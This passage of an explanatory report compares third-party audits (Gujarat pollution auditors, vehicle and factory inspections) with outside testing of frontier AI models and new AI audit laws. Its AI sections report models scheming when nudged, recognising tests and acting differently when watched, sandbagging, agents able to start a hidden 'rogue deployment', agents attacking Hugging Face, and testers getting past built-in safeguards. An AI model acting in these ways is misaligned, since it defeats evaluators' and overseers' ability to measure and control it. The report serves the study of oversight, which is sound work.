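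The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the result can't be explained by better auditors choosing to join the new one. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems. Over the whole trial, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. These firms evidently knew how to find violations, so incompetence alone does not explain their earlier reports. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' reports directly with back-checks, the estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

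### Less pollution, but little more compliance

The researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants" without distinguishing between the two.

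The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had histories of violations and other high samples.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. The reductions in pollution came from the worst polluters, most of which apparently remained over the limit. The board's penalties probably explain this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. After its own inspections, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the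 limit.

The reform therefore relied on a regulator willing to punish violations. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. It had largely ignored the audit reports, but plants could expect it to punish serious violations once it trusted the evidence. If the board had never punished anyone, honest reports would probably not have reduced pollution.

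More government inspections were not an easy substitute. The same researchers tested them in a parallel experiment, and in their grant report, reproduced by Grantome, they call the resulting improvements costly because the board had to inspect and threaten many plants to make a few clean up. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. The cost estimate includes the pollution-control equipment that plants installed but not the expense of running it.

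### Which part of the reform worked

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because there were too few plants to test the changes separately and every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy. Reports under the old system showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although the researchers did not introduce it at random.

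The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system if one of their readings at such a plant had recently been back-checked, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

The new fee was also almost twice the average price under the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have changed little, because auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. They also expect random assignment to fail if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, and back-checks to be weak if auditors can still attract clients with a reputation for leniency. These claims are plausible and fit the earlier illustrative calculation, but the trial did not test them.

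The measurements were also unusually easy to check, because a second team could visit the same chimney or drain, use the same method and compare its figure with a numerical limit. It would be much harder to back-check a judgement such as Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields such as financial auditing, where learning a client's business takes a long time.

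Some weaknesses of the old system remained. Plants still knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. Roughly 30% of the plants in the trial filed no report each year, and this share did not clearly differ between the two systems. The trial's two years may have been too short for the colleges doing the back-checks to start colluding with auditors.

A blogger writing as gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independently assigned auditors do better than those hired by the firms they audit. The blogger called the old system a "straw-man" baseline and noted that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. But the old system was not unusual, since makers also choose and pay the testers of toys, breast implants and cladding. And although the direction of the result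 was predictable, nobody could have predicted the 80% fall in false reports from common sense alone.

### Competition between vehicle inspection stations

Vehicle inspections provide evidence about one part of the Gujarat package, the client's freedom to choose the tester. Many governments require regular emissions tests but let drivers take their cars to any licensed private station. Each station tests thousands of cars, so researchers can look for patterns without running an experiment.

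In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2002) used California inspection records to study which station drivers chose next. Drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than one that had failed it. A station that honestly failed a car therefore lost future business, as assumed in the illustrative calculation. However, drivers whose cars fail may differ from other drivers, and some may leave because they disliked the repairs or the service.

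In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Bennett and colleagues interpret this as stations giving customers the illegal leniency they want. However, the number of competitors each station faced was not random. Areas with many stations may also have newer or better-maintained cars, and any such difference that the analysis missed would look like leniency.

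Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is worse when stations cannot compete freely on price, because leniency is then one of the few ways left to attract customers. If a proposal borrows only the fixed fee from Gujarat and still lets clients choose their tester, the fee stops clients from driving the price below the cost of an honest test, but it may encourage testers to compete on leniency. Bennett and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which a monopoly produces less corruption than two competing firms. Germany's regional boiler associations had a similar advantage.

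Leniency can also be outright fraud. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva 2015) looked for stations in Mexico City that tested a clean "donor" car in place of a dirty one. When a station reuses a donor, the emissions recorded for supposedly different cars tested in a row look too similar. Oliva estimated that about a tenth of car owners paid bribes of roughly $20 to pass the test. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from a statistical model. It measures how common one kind of cheating was, but the study did not compare different ways of choosing or paying the tester. The method also suggests a cheap check for regulators, who can search data they already hold for suspicious patterns.

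### Payment, training and familiarity among factory auditors

Global brands hire auditors to check for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid overtime at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, which supports rules that rotate individual auditors.

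Teams with less training or experience also found fewer violations. The Gujarat auditors could measure pollution properly when they had a reason to, but labour auditors have to notice problems such as blocked fire exits or falsified timesheets, and those without the skill will miss them even if they are independent. All-male teams also reported fewer violations than teams that included women.

This study's main weakness is that it had no back-checks. A short list of violations could mean a lenient auditor or a good factory, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't. The researchers could adjust for differences recorded in the data, but they had no way to check each report against the true state of the factory, whereas Duflo and colleagues could check pollution reports.

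### What Gujarat kept

The board approved a permanent reform in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, did not approve the changes until 2015. New software then began assigning auditors at random across the state, so neither plants nor officials could choose them. According to J-PAL, plants pay a fixed charge for each audit, so they cannot bargain over the price.

The approved scheme also included back-checks by academic experts. In 2019, 3ie found that the board still had not introduced them and that officials were reviewing the auditors' reports themselves. Nobody gave 3ie a reason, but it suggested that the cause might be a lack of staff and money or the influence of existing auditors. Its account of the reform does not mention paying auditors for accuracy. Gujarat thus kept the parts that stop plants from rewarding lenient auditors, but not the repeat measurements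 that would show whether auditors had become honest.

The board was still allotting auditors "through randomization" in 2020, according to *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice from the compliance firm Simpliance. The national audit office's 2022 review of air pollution control in Gujarat also describes the board as assigning auditors every year.

However, that review found problems in the reports themselves. In the chapter *Other important issues*, the audit office examined 26 reports from 2017 to 2019, on power stations, refineries and other industrial plants. Some of the auditors' air readings did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six reports gave the total amount of pollution emitted, and five of those totals were wrong. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public could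 not see any of the reports.

These findings show a regulator struggling to supervise its auditors. The state had cut the board's authorised posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, even though the number of permits the board had granted more than tripled between 2008 and 2020. The findings do not show that bias returned. Emissions vary from day to day, so honest readings taken at different times can disagree, and the audit office did not repeat any measurements.

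### From one state to a national scheme

Other states were slower to follow. Under an order from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), the board would select auditors at random and pay them from fees collected from plants. But 3ie found that as of 2019 neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied the Gujarat model, had changed its system. Both still relied on plants to certify their own compliance each year. Odisha's plan also exempted medium-risk plants from routine inspections if they submitted an audit. In Gujarat, the board still inspected plants that were audited, which gave them a reason to take the audits seriously.

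In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. Rule 13 requires random assignment, but two other clauses refer to audits that the project's owner assigns. The rules do not explain how these provisions fit together. If owner-assigned audits can meet legal requirements, owners can again favour lenient auditors.

The rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in a project or auditing their own earlier work for it. They leave audit fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest over who pays the auditors. The rules also require a designated agency to monitor auditors' performance, but do not specify how often it should repeat their measurements.

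The government gave that job to the National Productivity Council, a public body, in March 2026. As of June, auditors could not yet apply, according to the council's page *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. The auditors are meant to support the state pollution boards, where 5,671 of 11,562 posts were vacant in March 2025, according to Mongabay-India. Many boards may therefore lack the people to act on what the auditors find.

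## AI models: testing by agreement with the developer

Outside testers usually need the developer's consent to test a frontier model before its release, whereas Gujarat's pollution board can send an auditor to a factory without the owner's consent. A few 2026 laws require audits, but most outside testing of AI models depends on agreements that the developer can refuse. The developer also holds the only copies of an unreleased model, so outsiders cannot test it without an agreement.

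### The first outside tests

The best-known AI evaluator, METR, is a nonprofit that studies what AI models could do without human control. It began as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its work, the organization tested six models in December 2024 and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal.

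Governments have also set up testers. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The United States created a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither relies on developers' fees, but both have needed developers' permission to see unreleased models. In November 2024 they published the results of their joint pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases the American team got past the built-in safeguards it tested.

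CAISI can test a model without the developer's permission if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In September 2025, CAISI published the results of such tests on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a tester who has to wait for the weights to be published can't warn people about a model until after its release.

Evaluators have often had little time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved partway through training) as well as the final candidates for release. The assessors OpenAI named included METR, Apollo and both government institutes. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR complained of the short time it had to test o3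 and a smaller model, o4-mini. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Testers need time to find the instructions and tools that bring out a model's best performance, so a hurried test of dangerous abilities tends to err in the developer's favour.

### What the contracts allowed

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with assessors. By default, assessors received models that OpenAI intended to release. When a test required it, OpenAI also gave them versions with fewer safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what a model could do. Some assessors could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

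Sometimes assessors reviewed OpenAI's work instead of testing the model themselves. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked the assessors to criticise its methods. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

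OpenAI offers all its assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. The company says that payment never depends on the result.

The contracts gave OpenAI much more control over publication. They defined an unreleased model's outputs, and any work an assessor produced with them, as OpenAI's confidential information. One clause required assessors to submit publications for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews them for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit its review to those grounds. The contract's terms were also confidential, so an assessor could not freely tell readers about these restrictions. Another excerpt let researchers publish noncommercial work on publicly released models without approval.

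### From testing models to checking companies

METR has also reviewed developers' own arguments that their models are safe, which is closer to an audit than a test. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later report, METR saw the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions to the public version against four criteria (METR, 2026).

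These reviews have involved real scrutiny. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models automating research and development posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

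In a larger exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not make it hard to shut down.

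The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier agreements. However, each company could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the use of its private information. If a company had withdrawn after seeing an unfavourable draft, readers would not have known. The companies could also redact private information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

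METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. It also said that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Each of those omissions may have been reasonable, but they show that a tester can depend on a company without taking its money. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though developers also give it free tokens, the units they use to measure use of their models. The tester in the illustrative calculation feared losing future fees, whereas METR could lose future access, which donors cannot replace.

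### Two agreements in autumn 2026

Testing a finished model shortly before release misses much of the risk, because developers use their models internally long before then. This gap became prominent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

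In September Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both promised outsiders deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings.

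| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal tools and systems, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Veto | None over METR's reports | None over whole reports, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information; METR can disclose that it happened | OpenAI can request it for confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain how it affected their conclusions |
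| Delay | METR published a major assessment a week after finishing work on site | OpenAI can ask for a delay before publication |
| Money | METR took no payment for that assessment but used free tokens | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions. This lack of a veto is the clearest advance on the 2025 contracts. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

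OpenAI's assessors have different jobs. Six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and it is hard to see Goodfire's part as an independent check.

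The most detailed account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for behaviours such as deception. They can read raw chains of thought and many records of past training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each member of the team. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

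The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that internal models can be dangerous before release. Transluce will examine at least one such model and will be unable to tell the public what it finds. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee has authority over OpenAI, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance and not a public regulator.

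Unlike ordinary employees, Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to OpenAI staff whom the company has approved in advance. They can publish what they learn in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

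The critics are right that these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Boeing's internal messages and emails from the manufacturers in the Grenfell case revealed things that no formal report contained, and an evaluator who sees only documents prepared for others is likely to miss similar evidence. One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four evaluators are harder to placate or exclude than one. But the four have mostly different tasks, so they will rarely repeat each other's work the way Gujarat's back-checks did.

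### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's first major result from this kind of access was about the speed of AI research. If AI helps a company build better AI, progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up. Outsiders can track the scores of released models but cannot see how a company produced those models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

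METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main calculation used a combined index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

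Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

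METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report could not have worked out. The incentive to describe 1.97 as below two resembles the one that led Gujarat's auditors to report so many readings just under the limit. The comparison is limited, because Anthropic gave METR the private report and let it publish the discrepancy.

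The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could share its main conclusions and list which important evidence it had to leave out. It also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

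### Security, trade secrets and the evaluators' replies

Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions of METR's assessment removed information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic has a commercial motive for withholding that information, but there is also a safety argument for doing so, because anyone worried about fast AI progress has a reason not to publish ways to speed it up.

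Developers also have to worry that an evaluator will leak secrets or suffer a break-in. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has since spent more on security. METR (2026) says its rules already limited information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames.

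Embedding evaluators removes part of the problem, because they can work on the developer's machines and don't need to take copies of anything away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, makes this argument and recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are much shorter.

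Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to correct problems before evaluators publish them. Software security researchers often accept such delays, since publishing a flaw before the company fixes it helps attackers. This reason for delay is much weaker for a finding the company cannot patch, such as how quickly its research is accelerating.

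A deeper objection is that the public should not have to trust evaluators' judgement at all. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too immature for anyone to "verify" or "audit" safety in the usual sense. Without settled methods, experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. A laboratory can report that a toy passed a lead test because everyone agrees how to measure lead, but METR's finding that a risk is low depends heavily on how its staff weighed ambiguous evidence.

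Trade secrecy is a good reason to keep some evidence from competitors but a poor reason to keep it from a government. Aircraft makers give the FAA confidential designs, and European device makers give theirs to notified bodies. A public authority with the same unredacted material as METR could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to rivals.

### Models that recognise a test

Even full access to a model does not ensure that it will behave normally during a test. The model may recognize the test, because models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios often have telltale features such as an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing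 and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now more than a year old, scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92.

In joint research with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models acted differently when they were aware of evaluation or oversight. A 2025 experiment by the two organisations gave causal evidence that a model takes fewer covert actions when its reasoning treats a situation as a test of its alignment than when it does not. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

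Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, an evaluator who runs 1,000 of them should see about ten cases of misbehaviour. If it recognises 95% of them, only the other 50 can reveal any misbehaviour, so the expected number of cases falls to 0.5 and the evaluator has about a 60% chance of seeing none. Assigning evaluators at random or paying them from a common fund would not change these figures.

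A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI gave some assessors access to models' chains of thought, their written reasoning, partly because sandbagging might be visible only there. This access helps if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. One question in Apollo's four-month assessment is whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

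Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but it may be better to measure behaviour in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen was exposed. Apollo will look for subversion in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and METR will search records from training. These records cover real work, or at least tasks that no outside evaluator designed. Only the developer has them, so models' ability to recognise tests considerably strengthens the case for embedded access. Evaluators must still trust the records or check how the developer collects them. METR has done some of this checking. In three-week exercises in 2026, its staff found new weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for monitoring AI agents.

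### The American framework of June 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The administration said the order created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

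Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The argument for this view is that a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days may expect the same if it refuses to cooperate. It therefore has a strong reason to offer early access and to wait if officials ask, whatever the order calls the arrangement.

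The government says participation is voluntary, and unlike an aircraft maker, a developer does not have to apply for a permit. But the government has already shown that it can take a model off the market, so participation is now less voluntary in practice than it is under the order.

If this is a licensing system, it lacks protections that older ones had. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 had to give written reasons for refusing a certificate, and an owner could appeal. In early November 2026 the administration still refused to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. Without published criteria, a developer cannot know in advance what would count as a pass, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike. The government testers don't need fees or goodwill from developers, which gives them a kind of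 independence that METR lacks, but the public cannot judge how they use it.

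## AI laws that require, license or register auditors

A law can require developers to accept outside scrutiny that would otherwise need their consent, and AI laws do this in three ways. Some require an outside test of a model before release. Others require an auditor to check whether a developer has complied with the law or kept its published commitments. A third group licenses, designates or registers auditors. Most of the American laws of 2026 do only one of these things, and none requires outside testing of a frontier model before release.

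### New York City's bias audits

New York City was one of the first governments to require audits of AI systems. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

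The audit mostly consists of calculating what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then dividing that by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. The law bars anyone who helped build the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, from auditing it. But the city does not license auditors, and the companies they audit choose and pay them.

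Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 of them, less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example by outweighing every other criterion, and each employer judges whether its own tool does so. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

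The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Employers also had a reason not to disclose their ratios, because a bad one could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the fine for a violation was at most $1,500 a day.

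Laws on frontier models avoid part of this problem by using computing power and revenue to define who is covered, so a company cannot easily argue that it is exempt.

### The European Union's assessment routes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to show before sale that their systems comply with the act. A notified body, the kind of private certifier that also assesses medical devices, must assess some of these systems. For most of the uses the act lists as high-risk, makers assess their own systems.

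| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the maker fully follows harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if it does not or no such standards exist | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
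| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under those rules | 2 August 2028 |

The maker may choose any notified body, except that a public authority does this work for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical documents. It can also examine the training data and, if other evidence is not enough, the trained model. That is more access than TÜV Rheinland used at PIP, but the maker can still look for a lenient certifier.

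New York requires an outside auditor to measure bias in hiring software, but a bad result has no direct consequence. The EU instead sets legal requirements for the software on matters such as data quality and human oversight, but lets the maker decide whether it meets them.

The original deadlines were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in products, but the EU postponed both in 2026. The harmonised standards were late, and the European Commission had argued that makers could not prepare properly without them. Digital-rights groups objected that a delay would leave people without the act's protections for longer.

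Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but don't require a notified body to approve the models. The EU's Code of Practice for these developers, published in July 2025, adds a commitment to outside testing. The code is voluntary, though signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

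Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for serious risks as part of the assessment they complete before release. A developer need not use outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone suitable. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

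The exception for a failed search is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but the developer sets the terms. If it offers two weeks of access and a veto over publication, good evaluators may decline, and the developer could then argue that none were available. The Commission would need to examine the terms offered as well as the length of the search. Even with these gaps, the code comes closer to requiring a pre-release test of frontier models than any American law does.

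### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of large frontier developers. Its Senate Bill 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 7 July 2026. The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

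These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act.

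This audit checks compliance, and the act does not require a test before release. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will examine each new model, but skips this step for a model it releases in February 2028. The auditor should report the omission, but perhaps not until December, when the public has been using the model for ten months. If the developer had promised only a brief outside review and carried one out, the auditor might have no breach to report.

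The narrow scope also makes the audit feasible. An auditor doesn't need to know how to measure the risk of losing control of AI to check whether a company ran a test it promised, so Ajeya Cotra's objection that nobody yet knows how to verify AI safety is weaker here. This kind of audit could have caught the British Board of Agrément renewing a certificate without the data it had requested.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. These rules would prohibit a fee like the one quoted for the sham hip implant, but the auditor would still want to be hired again next year.

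Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. But the developer may require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security. If the developer applied them strictly, though, the auditor would have little evidence to support a finding that the developer disputes, and anyone who later reviewed the audit would have little evidence to check.

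In the report, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the act and name the people who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

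Only the attorney general can enforce the act in court, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A published finding that a company broke its own safety promises may therefore deter developers more than the fine does.

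OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill. The act requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may lack that expertise, and that AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence. Illinois does not license auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent, and it might reasonably choose the one who seems least likely to cause trouble.

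### California's abandoned audit duties

California regulated frontier developers before Illinois did, but did not require audits. An earlier version of SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The auditor's findings would have gone to the attorney general. Legislators dropped this requirement, and the enacted law instead requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

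*SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that legislators also removed audit duties from a bill on bias in health-care AI and from the state's first law on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, who argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standards for audits and auditors.

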